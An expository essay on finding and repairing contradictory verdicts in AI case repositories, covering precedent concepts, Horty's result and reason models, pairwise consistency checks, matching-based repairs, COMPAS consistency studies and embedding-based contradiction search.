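# Detecting and resolving contradictory verdicts in an AI case repository

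## What a case repository holds and when two verdicts contradict

An AI case repository is a collection of concrete situations that people might bring to an AI system, and judgments of how the system should respond to each. When a new request arrives, the system or the people who run it can look up similar situations and follow those judgments. This approach is modeled on common law, in which courts decide new disputes partly by looking at how courts decided earlier ones.

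Developers often steer AI systems with general rules instead, but these leave many questions open. For example, University of Washington researchers who work on case repositories ask on their project's website what "harmless" means for a chatbot in online therapy. A judged case answers at least one such question, and the judgment stored with it is called a verdict. But different people judge different cases, one at a time, so a repository can end up with the verdict "answer" for one question and "refuse" for another that is almost the same. A system that follows one of these verdicts then goes against the other.

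### Building a repository

In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng, Chen and colleagues described how to assemble a repository and tried the early steps on requests for legal advice. They started from 33 "seed" questions, many from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice. In one, the owner of a free mobile game with millions of American users asks what the company's legal strategy should include, given that it sells user data and runs ads.

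In August 2023 the team took these questions to 20 legal experts in six online workshops. The experts said which generic types of response they would be comfortable with a member of the public reading. They then explained which features of the question had influenced their choices, which Feng and colleagues call dimensions. For the game owner's question, the dimensions included whether the game operates in a state with a privacy law, whether minors play it, and what kind of data the company collects.

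Next, GPT-4 received a seed question, one dimension and a number, and wrote that many variants of the question, changing the detail for that dimension. Given the dimension "ad providers' data collection practices" and the number three, it wrote one version in which the ad companies collect no data, one in which they collect it separately, and one in which they collect it and share it with the game company.

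In the last step, members of the public rate responses as crowd workers. Each worker sees a case with five responses: a content-policy warning, a refusal that recommends a professional, a general answer, a specific answer with facts, and a follow-up question. The worker rates each response from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm the worker, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same thing. Workers can also edit variants to remove nonsensical details.

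Feng and colleagues report no ratings, and the project's website still lists pilot results as forthcoming. So the crowd half of the process is still a design, although the expert half has been tried. Caputo (2026) notes in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, written in 2024, that nobody had yet used the approach to train a language model. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, have since trained models on illustrative cases plus short safety rules. They found this worked better than long, detailed rules, though no panel of judges had decided the cases.

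Two features of the design make contradictions likely. GPT-4 changes one detail at a time, which fills the repository with nearly identical cases, and the team assigns cases to workers at random, so different people may well rate two such cases. Converting ratings into verdicts can also produce contradictions. If "appropriate" begins at an average of 3.5, two nearly identical cases that average 3.4 and 3.6 get opposite verdicts, even though the gap may have nothing to do with the detail that GPT-4 changed.

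Recorded verdicts can change a model's decisions when it consults the repository. The direct way to use a repository is to find past cases, select the relevant ones, and turn them into a judgment, as Chen and Zhang (2023) propose in *Case Law Grounding*. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of recorded verdicts in a similar setting in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They gave language models a written refund or claims policy, a request, and three past cases that were near-copies of the request. On 65 requests under paraphrases of nine public policies, switching the three recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve", with the policy and facts unchanged, raised approvals by about 42 percentage points in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and about 33 in GPT-5.6 Luna.

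Yao and colleagues picked requests that were close calls for DeepSeek, so verdicts on easy requests would probably shift less. The three past cases in these comparisons also agreed with each other, so the figures measure the effect of stored verdicts but not how a model handles past cases that disagree. In a separate DeepSeek run, the effect dropped from 43 points to 9 when the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. A stored verdict has the most effect when its case is a near-copy of the new request, and the variant-writing step produces many near-copies. If two of them have opposite verdicts, the answer to a hard request could depend on which one the search returns.

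### What an entry can store

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* lists five parts of a court's judgment: the facts, the disputed legal question, the reasoning, the ruling on that question, and the result. A repository entry can contain just the facts and a verdict. Feng and colleagues ask that a complete entry contain a case and a judgment of which responses are appropriate.

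Three more fields matter: the reason for the verdict, the judge who gave it, and the date. The crowd-rating task collects scores without explanations, so the reason field would be empty for its verdicts. The experts gave reasons, but the workshops produced a list of dimensions.

There is some evidence that the judge's identity is worth keeping. Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, a fuller account of the expert study, found that experts who used AI more were more open to detailed, customised responses. (The project's counts vary. Cheong and colleagues give seven workshops, seven response types and 25 dimensions, while a poster by Feng, Chen and colleagues, also titled *Case Repositories*, gives six workshops and 28 dimensions.)

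Date and judge become essential when the facts alone cannot settle a conflict. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, therefore model each legal case as a set of facts, a court, an outcome and a position in time. The methods in the later sections make different demands:

| Method | What it needs from each entry |
|---|---|
| Testing for contradictions among factors | Facts sorted by the verdict they favour; the verdict; also the reason, if the test compares reasons |
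| Comparing cases written as text | The full wording of the situation; the verdict |
| Telling noise from lasting disagreement | Each individual verdict, with its judge and date |
| Distinguishing | All recorded facts, including those that played no part in the verdict; ideally the reason |
| Ranking judges and overruling | Facts, verdict, judge and date |
| Deciding a new case despite contradictions | Facts and verdict; judge and date if they break the tie |
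| Training a model to represent disagreement | Each individual verdict, before any averaging |

It is cheap to record a judge and a date when the verdict comes in, and often impossible to reconstruct them afterwards.

### Four terms from law

A *precedent* is a stored case that someone uses to decide a later one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of authority an earlier decision can have. It can be good evidence of the right answer, because the people who made it were well informed and had time to think. Or it can bind a later judge simply because they made it, even if the judge believes they were wrong.

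A *binding* precedent has authority of the second kind, meaning the later decision-maker must follow it unless one of the exceptions below applies. Caputo explains that precedents bind vertically, when higher courts bind lower ones, and can also bind horizontally, when a court's past decisions bind that same court. An AI repository has no courts, so its designers have to choose whose verdicts bind whom. The University of Washington team argues that people's preferences about AI are sometimes irreconcilable, and that verdicts can guide a system only if the community accepts the process behind them as legitimate.

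*Distinguishing* means declining to apply a precedent because the new case differs from it in a relevant way. Suppose a court has ruled that someone who receives trust property as a gift, in breach of the trust, must return it. If a later recipient has already used such a gift as security for a loan, a court may distinguish her case and let her keep the property. The earlier decision still applies to recipients who haven't borrowed against theirs.

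*Overruling* goes further because it removes the earlier decision's binding force. A lower court cannot overrule a higher one, and an appeal court can usually overrule its own earlier decision only if it finds that decision "clearly" or "plainly" wrong, rather than merely disagreeing with it.

### Two stored cases and a new one

A small example will serve for the rest of the discussion. A chatbot receives legal questions and has two options, "answer" and "refuse". Four facts bear on the choice. Each is a *factor*, a fact that counts in favour of one verdict:

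- **a1** (for answering): the asker names the jurisdiction
- **a2** (for answering): she cannot afford a lawyer
- **a3** (for answering): the question is about procedure
- **r1** (for refusing): a court deadline is days away

The experts in the study by Cheong and colleagues raised geographic location and access to resources, which are close to a1 and a2. Whether r1 favours refusing is debatable, because a bad answer is hard to repair so close to the deadline, but a person with no time left may also need help most. Sorting facts into factors is itself a judgment, and the example takes that judgment as given.

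| Case | Factors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | a1, r1 | answer |
| B | a1, a2, a3, r1 | refuse |
| X | a1, a2, r1 | not yet decided |

The askers in Case A and Case X both name the jurisdiction and face a close deadline. The asker in X also cannot afford a lawyer, which is another reason to answer, and X adds no reason against answering, so if "answer" was right for A, it should be right for X.

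Case B has the same deadline as X, and that deadline was enough to justify a refusal in B even though three factors favoured answering. Only two factors favour answering in X, so if "refuse" was right for B, it should be right for X.

Both arguments rest on the *a fortiori constraint* (Latin for "with stronger reason"), which says that a case at least as strong for a verdict as an earlier case must receive the same verdict. Neither argument is flawed, but the chatbot can't follow both.

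Cases A and B conflicted before X arose. Case B contains everything that favoured answering in A, plus two more factors on the same side, yet its verdict is "refuse". Di Florio and colleagues prove in general that, under this constraint, two precedents with opposite verdicts can both apply to a new case only if they already conflict with each other. A repair therefore has to address A and B, since deciding X alone would leave both in place for the next person who asks.

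Real legal factors produce the same pattern. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025) give a trade-secret example in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*. In the first case, the plaintiff took security measures but disclosed the secret to outsiders, and the product could be reverse-engineered. The plaintiff won. In the second, the plaintiff took security measures, the defendant obtained the secret by deceit, and the product could again be reverse-engineered. The defendant won, although the plaintiff's position was stronger on both points where the cases differ. A third case with all four facts should therefore go to the plaintiff under the first precedent and to the defendant under the second.

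### Four things people call inconsistency

From here on, a *contradiction* is a pair of stored cases whose verdicts cannot both be followed under the stated rule of constraint. A *consistent repository* contains no such pair. People also use "inconsistent" more loosely, for problems that need different remedies.

**Judges split on one case.** Suppose 60 of 100 crowd workers would answer Case A and 40 would refuse. This disagreement is within a single entry, so it isn't a contradiction between cases. If the repository stores only the majority's verdict, the split is lost. Splits seem common among experts. Cheong and colleagues report "limited consensus" on how a system should respond, with some experts resisting any use of language models for legal questions. Their data are weaker evidence of splits on any particular question, though. Each expert picked two to four questions to judge, so each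 seed question received roughly one to two and a half judgments on average. Part of the spread in preferred responses may therefore come from experts judging different questions.

**Near-identical cases carry opposite verdicts.** Two askers might both name the jurisdiction and face a deadline, one on Thursday and the other on Friday, yet the repository's verdict is "answer" for one and "refuse" for the other. If the day of the week is irrelevant, the two cases have the same factors and contradict each other. Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers*, count a pair like this, with the same facts and different outcomes, as an inconsistency. But if the Friday asker is also sixteen years old, the verdicts may be compatible, since the experts thought a user's age mattered. Opposite verdicts on similar cases are therefore grounds for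 suspicion, but someone still has to check whether the small difference is relevant.

**A stronger case gets the opposite verdict from a weaker one.** Cases A and B are an example. B has two factors that A lacks, and the full text of the two questions could share very little wording. A search for near-duplicates might well miss such a pair, but a comparison of factors finds it immediately.

**Two verdicts can rest on opposite rankings of the same reasons.** In one case, an asker who names the jurisdiction (a1) and has a close deadline (r1) asks about procedure (a3). The judge answers and gives a3 as her reason, which ranks a3 above r1. In another case, an asker who cannot afford a lawyer (a2) also asks about procedure with a close deadline. The judge refuses because of the deadline, which ranks r1 above a2 and a3 together, and so above a3 alone. Liu and colleagues treat a collection as inconsistent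 when its cases rank two reasons both ways like this. The pair still satisfies the a fortiori constraint, because each case has a factor for answering that the other lacks and neither is stronger overall. The two verdicts contradict each other only if the repository binds later decisions to earlier reasons as well as to earlier verdicts, and nobody can check for this contradiction unless the judges wrote down their reasons.

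## Finding contradictions among cases described by factors

The philosopher John Horty has defined these last two problems exactly. His *result model* covers stronger cases that get the opposite verdict, and his *reason model* covers verdicts that rank the same reasons in opposite ways. In both models, finding a contradiction means comparing two lists of factors, which a short program can do for a whole repository.

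### The result model and the reason model

In the result model, an entry is a set of factors plus a verdict. An "answer" case and a "refuse" case contradict each other when the refuse case has every answer-factor of the answer case and has no refuse-factor that the answer case lacks. In symbols, let P(S) be the factors in case S that favour answering, and N(S) those that favour refusing. If S got "answer" and T got "refuse", they contradict each other exactly when

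P(S) ⊆ P(T) and N(T) ⊆ N(S),

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Van Woerkom (2025), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, a doctoral thesis on Horty's models, proves that a repository is inconsistent exactly when it contains such a pair, so nobody has to examine groups of three or more cases.

Cases A and B meet both conditions, since A's only answer-factor (a1) is also in B and B's only refuse-factor (r1) is also in A. The test doesn't show which verdict is wrong, because each case is equally a reason to change the other's verdict.

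In the reason model, each entry also stores the judge's reason, which is some or all of the factors that favour her verdict. By deciding the case, she ranks that reason above the set of all the opposing factors. Any set of factors that includes her reason must then also outweigh any subset of those opposing factors. A repository is inconsistent if its cases rank some reason U above V and also V above U.

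Van Woerkom proves that checking that definition also reduces to comparing pairs of cases. Two cases with opposite verdicts contradict each other exactly when each one's reason is present in the other. In Case A the only factor for answering is a1, and in Case B the only factor for refusing is r1, so those must be the reasons. Since a1 is present in B and r1 is present in A, the two cases contradict each other under this definition as well.

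In the last example of the previous section, one judge answered because of a3 and another refused because of r1. The result model allows that pair, but the reason model does not, because the refused case also contains a3 and the answered case also contains r1.

Every contradiction in the result model is also one in the reason model, because if Case B has all of Case A's answer-factors, it has whichever of them the judge gave as her reason. One program can run both tests. Van Woerkom shows that to test for contradictions in the reason model, the program can delete from each case the factors that favoured the verdict but weren't part of the reason, and then apply the result model. In the example, this reduces the answered case from a1, a3 and r1 to a3 and r1, and the contradiction now appears in the result model.

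If the judges gave no reasons, the choice between the result model and the reason model makes no difference. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) treats the result model as a special case of the reason model in which every factor on the winning side counts as the reason. This assumes as little as possible about a verdict, since the judge might have needed only one of those factors. The number of contradictions among unexplained crowd verdicts is therefore a lower bound on the number there would be if the workers had explained the same verdicts.

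### How many comparisons the test needs

Taken literally, the reason model's definition requires comparing every possible reason for answering with every possible reason for refusing. Any set of factors on one side is a possible reason, so m answer-factors give 2^m reasons and n refuse-factors give 2^n. That makes 2^(m+n) pairs, as Canavotto (2022) points out in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*. By one count, the experts in the legal-advice study named 28 dimensions. If each dimension gave one factor, there would be about 268 million pairs, and each additional factor would double that number.

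Comparing stored cases avoids this growth. The program puts the "answer" cases in one list and the "refuse" cases in another, pairs each case in the first list with each case in the second, and runs its model's test on every pair. With p "answer" cases and q "refuse" cases, that takes p × q checks. A repository with 600 "answer" and 400 "refuse" cases needs 240,000 checks, which an ordinary laptop can finish in about a second. Extra factors make each check slightly longer but don't add checks.

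When a new verdict arrives, the program only has to compare it with the cases on the other side, so a new "answer" needs 400 checks and a new "refuse" needs 600. It makes sense to run these before storing the verdict, while the judge can still be asked about it. (Canavotto finds a similar saving for the weaker rule that a decision must add no new contradictions, which matters when the repository already contains some.)

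### When an entry leaves facts out

People who write to a chatbot rarely mention every relevant fact. If an asker says nothing about money, factor a2 (she cannot afford a lawyer) might be true or false. A repository that lists only the factors present records her case the same way as that of someone who has said she can afford one.

Van Woerkom adapts the result model to entries that mark each factor as present, absent or unknown. A precedent then applies to a new case only if the new case is known to match every fact that supported the precedent's verdict. The new case doesn't have to match facts that were unknown in the precedent, since the judge decided without them.

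This makes a new kind of conflict possible. Suppose we add a factor r2, "the asker is a minor", which favours refusing. One judge decides to answer in a case with a1 and r1, and another decides to refuse in a case with a2 and r2. Neither entry records anything about the remaining factors. The two precedents don't apply to each other's cases, so the repository passes the test. But both precedents apply to a case with all four factors, and they require opposite verdicts.

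Van Woerkom calls this an "inconsistency waiting to happen" and proves that it cannot occur when every entry is complete. The thesis has only a constructed example, but real ones seem likely to occur in a repository of chat messages.

A small change to the pairwise test catches these pairs too. An answer case S and a refuse case T can conflict over some future case unless an answer-factor present in S is marked absent in T, or a refuse-factor present in T is marked absent in S. The changed test still takes p × q checks, but it only works if the repository distinguishes "absent" from "unknown".

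### The smallest repair

Once the program has listed the contradictory pairs, someone has to decide which entries to change. One natural aim is to delete as few as possible. The repository can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each case and a line between each contradictory pair. Deleting at least one of the two cases joined by each line makes the repository consistent.

For graphs in general, nobody knows a fast way to find the smallest set of dots that touches every line. With only two verdicts, however, every line joins an "answer" case to a "refuse" case. Such a graph is called bipartite, and it makes the problem easy. The solution uses a maximum matching, which is the largest set of lines in which no two share a case. Each line in the matching needs its own deletion, so the repair must delete at least as many cases as the matching has lines. By König's theorem, that many deletions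 are always enough in a bipartite graph.

Standard algorithms find the matching, and from it the deletions, in a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of lines times the square root of the number of cases. A repository of 1,000 cases, with 600 answers and 400 refusals, has at most 240,000 lines, which gives under ten million steps.

Here is the calculation for Cases A and B and two new cases:

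| Case | Factors | Verdict | Contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a1, r1 | answer | B, C |
| B | a1, a2, a3, r1 | refuse | A, D |
| C | a1, a3, r1 | refuse | A |
| D | a2, r1 | answer | B |

The lines A–C and B–D have no case in common, so at least two deletions are necessary. Two are enough, but they can be chosen in three ways. Deleting A and D leaves only refusals, deleting B and C leaves only answers, and deleting A and B leaves one of each. These repairs would produce very different chatbots, and the method gives no basis for preferring any of them.

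Under the result model, the smallest number of verdict changes that makes a repository consistent equals the smallest number of deletions that does. Liu and colleagues prove that a repository is consistent exactly when some rule covering every possible combination of factors reproduces all of its verdicts and obeys the a fortiori constraint. The cases left after the smallest deletion are consistent, so such a rule exists for them. Restoring each deleted case with the verdict this rule assigns to it makes the whole repository consistent. Fewer changes could not work, because deleting the changed cases would then be a smaller repair than the smallest deletion.

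The number of possible verdicts matters more. The crowd-rating task has five types of response, some of which form a scale, such as refusal, general answer and specific answer. If the only constraint is that a stronger case must not get a lower verdict on the scale, matching still finds the smallest set of cases to delete. A follow-up question has no obvious place on the scale. When verdicts have no order, the graph may lack helpful structure, and finding the smallest set is then NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every such problem. A simple method still deletes at most twice as many cases as necessary. It picks any contradictory pair, deletes both cases, and repeats until no contradictory pairs are left.

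The smallest repair can also delete the better verdict. Suppose Case A contradicts four refusals: B, C, a case with the same factors as X, and another entry with exactly A's factors. Deleting A removes all four contradictions, and keeping A requires four deletions, so the smallest repair deletes A. But a panel of experts may have discussed A at length, while one hurried worker refused the other four, all variants that GPT-4 wrote from one seed question. Counting deletions would then treat that worker's habit as four independent opinions.

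Weights can correct for this. If deleting the panel's verdict carries a penalty of five points and deleting a crowd verdict carries a penalty of one, the repair with the lowest total penalty keeps A and deletes the four refusals. With two possible verdicts, computers can solve the weighted problem efficiently too. Justifying the weights is harder, since they amount to a ranking of the judges.

### Consistency in the COMPAS data

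Researchers in Utrecht and Groningen have run the result model on data about criminal defendants in the United States. The percentages below show what can make a collection of cases look contradictory. They aren't forecasts for a repository of moral judgments about how an AI system should respond, because the data contains no such judgments.

COMPAS is a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published data on people COMPAS had scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Much of the data is numerical, so the researchers used a later version of Horty's model in which features can take many values. One person is at least as strong a case for "will reoffend" as another if he is at least as young, has at least as many prior offences, and so on for every feature.

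Their main measure is the *consistency percentage*, the share of cases that contradict no other case. If k of n cases contradict at least one other case, the percentage is 100 × (1 − k/n).

In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, a journal article with the same main title as the later thesis, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) first measured consistency using what defendants actually did. They described 5,873 people by age, sex, seriousness of the charge, days in jail, days in custody and number of prior offences. The "verdict" was whether the person reoffended within two years. Only 473 cases were free of contradictions, a consistency of 8.1%.

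A small number of cases produced all the constraints. The article defines a *landmark* as a case whose verdict doesn't follow from another case with the same verdict. The data contained 88 landmarks, and any verdict that follows from some case in the data also follows from a landmark. A person reviewing a repository could therefore begin with its landmarks instead of reading every entry.

Two landmarks contradict the most cases, and together they contradict about three quarters of the 5,400 inconsistent ones. One is a 23-year-old man with a felony charge, 70 days in jail and 11 prior offences, who did not reoffend. Under the a fortiori constraint, nobody with a lower risk on every feature should have reoffended, but 1,765 such people did. The other is a 49-year-old woman with a misdemeanour charge, no days in jail and no prior offences, who did reoffend. Her case contradicts those of 2,296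 people who did not.

The consistency percentage can therefore make a collection look much harder to repair than it is. In the example with one answer and four refusals, all five cases are in a contradiction, so consistency is 0%, but deleting the answer removes every contradiction. In the COMPAS data, 2,617 of the inconsistent cases were people who reoffended. Deleting them would remove every contradiction, so at least 55% of the cases could stay, even though only 8.1% count as consistent. It would be sensible to report the size of the smallest repair next to the percentage.

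The low figure can also be explained by the data, which record whether defendants reoffended. As van Woerkom and colleagues note, an elderly woman who reoffends doesn't set a precedent that other defendants then follow. To check this, they kept only age and number of prior offences, on which consistency was 4.2%, and replaced the real outcomes with the output of a simple rule. The rule predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. Consistency rose to 100%. So the test does find a decision-maker consistent if they follow a suitable rule and the data include the facts that the rule uses.

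The COMPAS program itself makes decisions, and its developers have said it calculates risk scores with regression models. Van Woerkom proves that a broad family of such models, which includes linear and logistic regression, always gives consistent results. Each input pushes the score in a fixed direction, so a person with at least as much risk on every input as another person can't get a lower score.

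In *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (2024), van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues tested the consistency of COMPAS scores in 11,671 records. They tested the scores for failing to appear in court, reoffending and violent reoffending, each in three formats and with three ways of setting the directions of the features. All 27 consistency percentages were between 0% and 14%.

They think the most likely cause of the contradictions is missing inputs. For example, COMPAS uses information about drug problems and education that ProPublica never received. Suppose a 30-year-old woman with one prior offence gets a risk score of 5, and a 25-year-old woman with two gets a 4. The younger woman looks riskier on both features, so the scores contradict each other. If the older woman also has much worse drug problems, the contradiction disappears.

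The program's recommended level of supervision allowed a better test, because it depends mainly on risk scores that are in the data. When the inputs were raw scores, 84% of cases were consistent. Consistency rose to 100% with decile scores, which place each person in one of ten bands relative to a comparison group.

That increase should have been impossible. Sorting scores into bands can turn a small difference into a tie, but it should never reverse the order of two people, so it can only preserve contradictions or add new ones. The researchers found reversals in the records. One man's raw score of 0.14 had become a 7, while another's 0.11 had become an 8. They concluded that the data contained a conversion error, which earlier work on this much-studied dataset seemed to have missed. COMPAS might instead use different comparison groups for different people, but they thought this unlikely,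 partly because the two men were fairly close in age, at 23 and 31.

In the 2025 thesis, van Woerkom returns to the anomaly and connects it to those comparison groups, which COMPAS calls norm groups. Van Woerkom recovers information about the groups with a graph-colouring algorithm, which divides items into groups so that no two conflicting items are together. On this account, the apparent error was due at least partly to another missing fact, the group each person was compared with.

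### Omitted factors, wrong polarity and matters of degree

A missing factor can make a careful judge look inconsistent. If the asker in Case B had said she planned to use the answer to hide money from a court, the refusal would be easy to understand. But a repository that records only a1, a2, a3 and r1 would still report a contradiction with Case A. Adding the missing factor is often the right repair, and lawyers do the same when they distinguish a precedent.

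Using too many factors can hide contradictions. In the result model, a new factor can remove contradictions but cannot create one, because it only adds a condition that a contradictory pair must satisfy. With enough factors, hardly any two cases are comparable. Suppose 600 answers and 400 refusals were assigned at random, and each of 28 factors had a probability of one half of being present in each case. An answer and a refusal would then contradict each other with probability (3/4)^28, or about 1 in 3,150. Only about 76 of the 240,000 pairs would be contradictory, even though the verdicts were random. With 10 factors, the same random assignment would produce about 13,500 contradictory pairs.

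Real factors don't occur independently, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Still, finding few contradictions is weak evidence of careful judging when the cases have little in common. The test is most informative for near-copies that GPT-4 writes from one seed question. Two variants that differ in a single factor are always comparable, and they contradict each other whenever adding that factor shifts the verdict away from the side it favors.

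The test also depends on the *polarity* of the factors on which two cases differ, meaning which verdict each factor favours. If a close deadline (r1) favours answering instead, Cases A and B still contradict each other, because both have it. But suppose a2 favours refusing, because someone who cannot afford a lawyer has nobody to check a bad answer. Case B then has a factor favouring refusal that Case A lacks, and the contradiction disappears.

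Some facts help a claim in some cases and hurt it in others. Van Woerkom and colleagues tested 99,988 artificial cases about a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. An exact rule decided every case, so no decision was mistaken. Living close to the hospital helps the claim if the spouse is an in-patient and hurts it if the spouse is an out-patient. The model, however, requires distance to affect the claim in the same direction in every case. Consistency was 71.1% with one statistical method of choosing directions and 48.5% with another. The researchers then removed distance, type of patient and sex, whose effects depended on other features, and adjusted the rule to match. Consistency rose to 100%.

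Facts about chatbot users can interact in the same way. Asking for exact medication doses might count in favour of answering when the user is a nurse, but in favour of refusing when she has just described a suicidal crisis. A repository could store each combination as a separate factor, but only after someone has noticed the interaction.

Yes-or-no factors also leave out differences of degree. Suppose two askers have identical factors, including r1, a deadline that is days away. The one with nine days left gets an answer, and the one with three gets a refusal. If a closer deadline favours refusing, the verdicts are compatible, but the test reports a contradiction because r1 is simply present in both cases. Van Woerkom shows that sorting a feature into coarser bands should lower consistency in general. If the bands keep the original order, they can create false contradictions but cannot hide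 real ones. A repository that stores the number of days next to r1 can therefore run the simple test first and use the exact figures to recheck only the pairs that fail.

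## Finding contradictions among cases written as text

The formal test compares lists of factors, but people write to chatbots in prose, and the repository that Feng and colleagues designed stores whole questions. A program can't directly tell whether one paragraph makes a stronger case for answering than another. But it can find pairs of cases that look alike, and a language model can then read each pair and judge whether the verdicts contradict each other.

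### From stored text to flagged pairs

The usual pipeline starts with an embedding model, which turns the text of each case into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers). Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and falls towards 0 as the texts have less in common.

For each case, the program then retrieves the most similar cases, called nearest neighbours. It only has to search cases with the opposite verdict. A language model compares the two cases in each pair, and people review the pairs it flags.

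Retrieval is there to save money. A repository of 10,000 cases has 10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 pairs, or about 50 million. At a tenth of a cent per pair, it would cost about $50,000 to have a language model read them all. With 15 neighbours per case there are at most 150,000 pairs, which would cost $150. (There are fewer if cases appear in each other's lists, because each such pair needs only one comparison.)

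France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, the Cour de cassation, has a project to help find divergences in its own case law. It reports interesting results in similarity search, automatic summaries and sorting by keyword. These help people find rulings to compare, but they don't do the comparison.

That comparison should be a separate job. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested six models on tax cases whose stated facts conflicted. The strongest models reported the conflict when asked to verify a case, but when asked to solve the same case, they ignored the conflict and gave the answer they would have given without it. A chatbot that consults two clashing precedents while answering a user may well ignore the clash too.

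Once reviewers confirm a contradiction, the repository needs a place to record it. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) describes a system for Indian case law that stores a conflict as a link between two cases. If a proposed answer cites both cases, the system reports an unresolved conflict and low confidence.

### How many flagged pairs are real

Suppose 1% of the 150,000 retrieved pairs, or 1,500, are real contradictions. Suppose also that the language model flags 90% of them (its *sensitivity*) and passes 95% of the compatible pairs (its *specificity*). It then flags 1,350 real contradictions and misses 150. But it also flags 5% of the 148,500 compatible pairs, which adds 7,425 false alarms. Its *precision*, the share of flagged pairs that are real contradictions, is 1,350 ÷ 8,775, or about 15%.

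Reviewers would therefore reject more than five pairs for every one they confirmed. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would hardly help, since precision would still be only 17%. Specificity matters much more, because there are 99 compatible pairs for every real contradiction:

| Specificity | Real contradictions flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,350 | 7,425 | 15% |
| 99% | 1,350 | 1,485 | 48% |
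| 99.9% | 1,350 | about 149 | 90% |

One way to raise precision is to have a second model check the 8,775 flagged pairs. If it had the same error rates as the first model and its mistakes were independent, 1,215 real contradictions and about 371 false alarms would remain, a precision of 77%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because a relevant difference that one model overlooks is likely to be subtle, so the other may overlook it too.

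None of these figures count contradictions outside the 150,000 pairs. If retrieval misses a pair, no improvement in the later steps can recover it.

### Why similar wording is a poor guide

One user writes, "My mother has given me power of attorney. How do I move money out of her account?" Another sends the same message with "refused" in place of "given." Because only one word differs, the two requests' vectors will be very close, but "answer" is a reasonable verdict for the first and "refuse" for the second.

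According to *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), the Justice part of the ETHICS dataset contains each claim in four minimally edited variants with opposing labels. *RLJP* (2025) uses embeddings to find "confusable cases", legal cases with very similar facts and different outcomes. It treats them as hard tests for legal rules, without assuming that one of the outcomes is wrong. A repository full of GPT-4 variants that each change one detail would contain many such pairs, and nearest-neighbour search would rank them first.

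Real contradictions can also share very little wording, as Cases A and B might. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) describes an example from AI-assisted programming in which a new rule about preserving data types conflicted with a stored rule about invalid input, though the two had no vocabulary in common. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 each received the whole store and had five attempts to name the rules that conflicted with the new one, but neither ever named the right rule. Of eleven pairs deliberately written as opposites, one model found nine and the other found five. These samples are tiny and artificial, but better retrieval alone would not have prevented the failures, because the models already had every rule in front of them.

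One possible remedy is to have a model write the question each case raises, then embed that question instead of the full text. Two cases about very different families might both become "May a chatbot help someone move a relative's money?" Their embeddings would then be close together, but the question could leave out an important detail, such as a power of attorney, so the comparison step should still use the full text.

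A model's verdict can also depend on how a case is told. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole. Small surface edits reversed 7.5% of verdicts, which is about what random variation would produce, since verdicts changed on 4–13% of dilemmas when models were given the same text again. Changing the point of view reversed 24.3%, although the moral conflict was the same. The models weren't asked to compare cases, but the result suggests that a model might mistake a change in point of view for a relevant difference. Rewriting both cases from the same point of view before comparing them might help.

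### Results on rulings, facts and policies

Nobody seems to have published a test of this pipeline on moral verdicts or on cases about how an AI system should respond. The closest tests use court rulings, encyclopedia facts and written policies.

*CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) is the closest work to the pipeline. Putta and colleagues used a language model to turn summaries of US Supreme Court cases into short legal claims. After cleaning, they had 7,583 claims, which made more than 25 million pairs from different cases. They first tried a small, standard model for detecting contradictions between sentences, but it performed so badly that they discarded its results. They then sampled up to 1,000 pairs from each band of cosine similarity and used a larger model to look for contradictions. About 95% of the contradictions it found were in pairs with a similarity between 0.70 and 0.95.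 Only 199,203 pairs in the full set were in that range, and the model flagged 1,946 of them (0.98%) as contradictions.

Even if every flag had been a false alarm, the model would have classified about 99% of compatible pairs correctly, which is better than the 95% specificity assumed above. But it may have missed many contradictions, and we can't tell from these figures how many. Human annotators later accepted 44 of 59 claims that the pipeline had marked as overruled, compared with about nine in ten of the other claims. They saw only claims that had passed further checks against dates and court records, so the precision of the original 1,946 flags is unknown.

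The similarity range may also leave out more contradictions than it seems to, because Putta and colleagues took roughly equal samples from bands of very unequal size. If a low-similarity band held five million pairs and one in a thousand were a contradiction, the sample would contain about one contradiction, but the band would contain 5,000, more than the pipeline flagged in total. When choosing a cut-off this way, it would be better to weight each band by its size.

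*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CLAIRE. It takes one fact, searches Wikipedia for passages that might contradict it, reads them, and searches again based on what it found, retrieving 15 passages each time. CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts. People checked the flags and confirmed 23, a precision of 52%. So at least 3.3% of the facts contradicted something else in Wikipedia, with a margin of error of 1.7 points.

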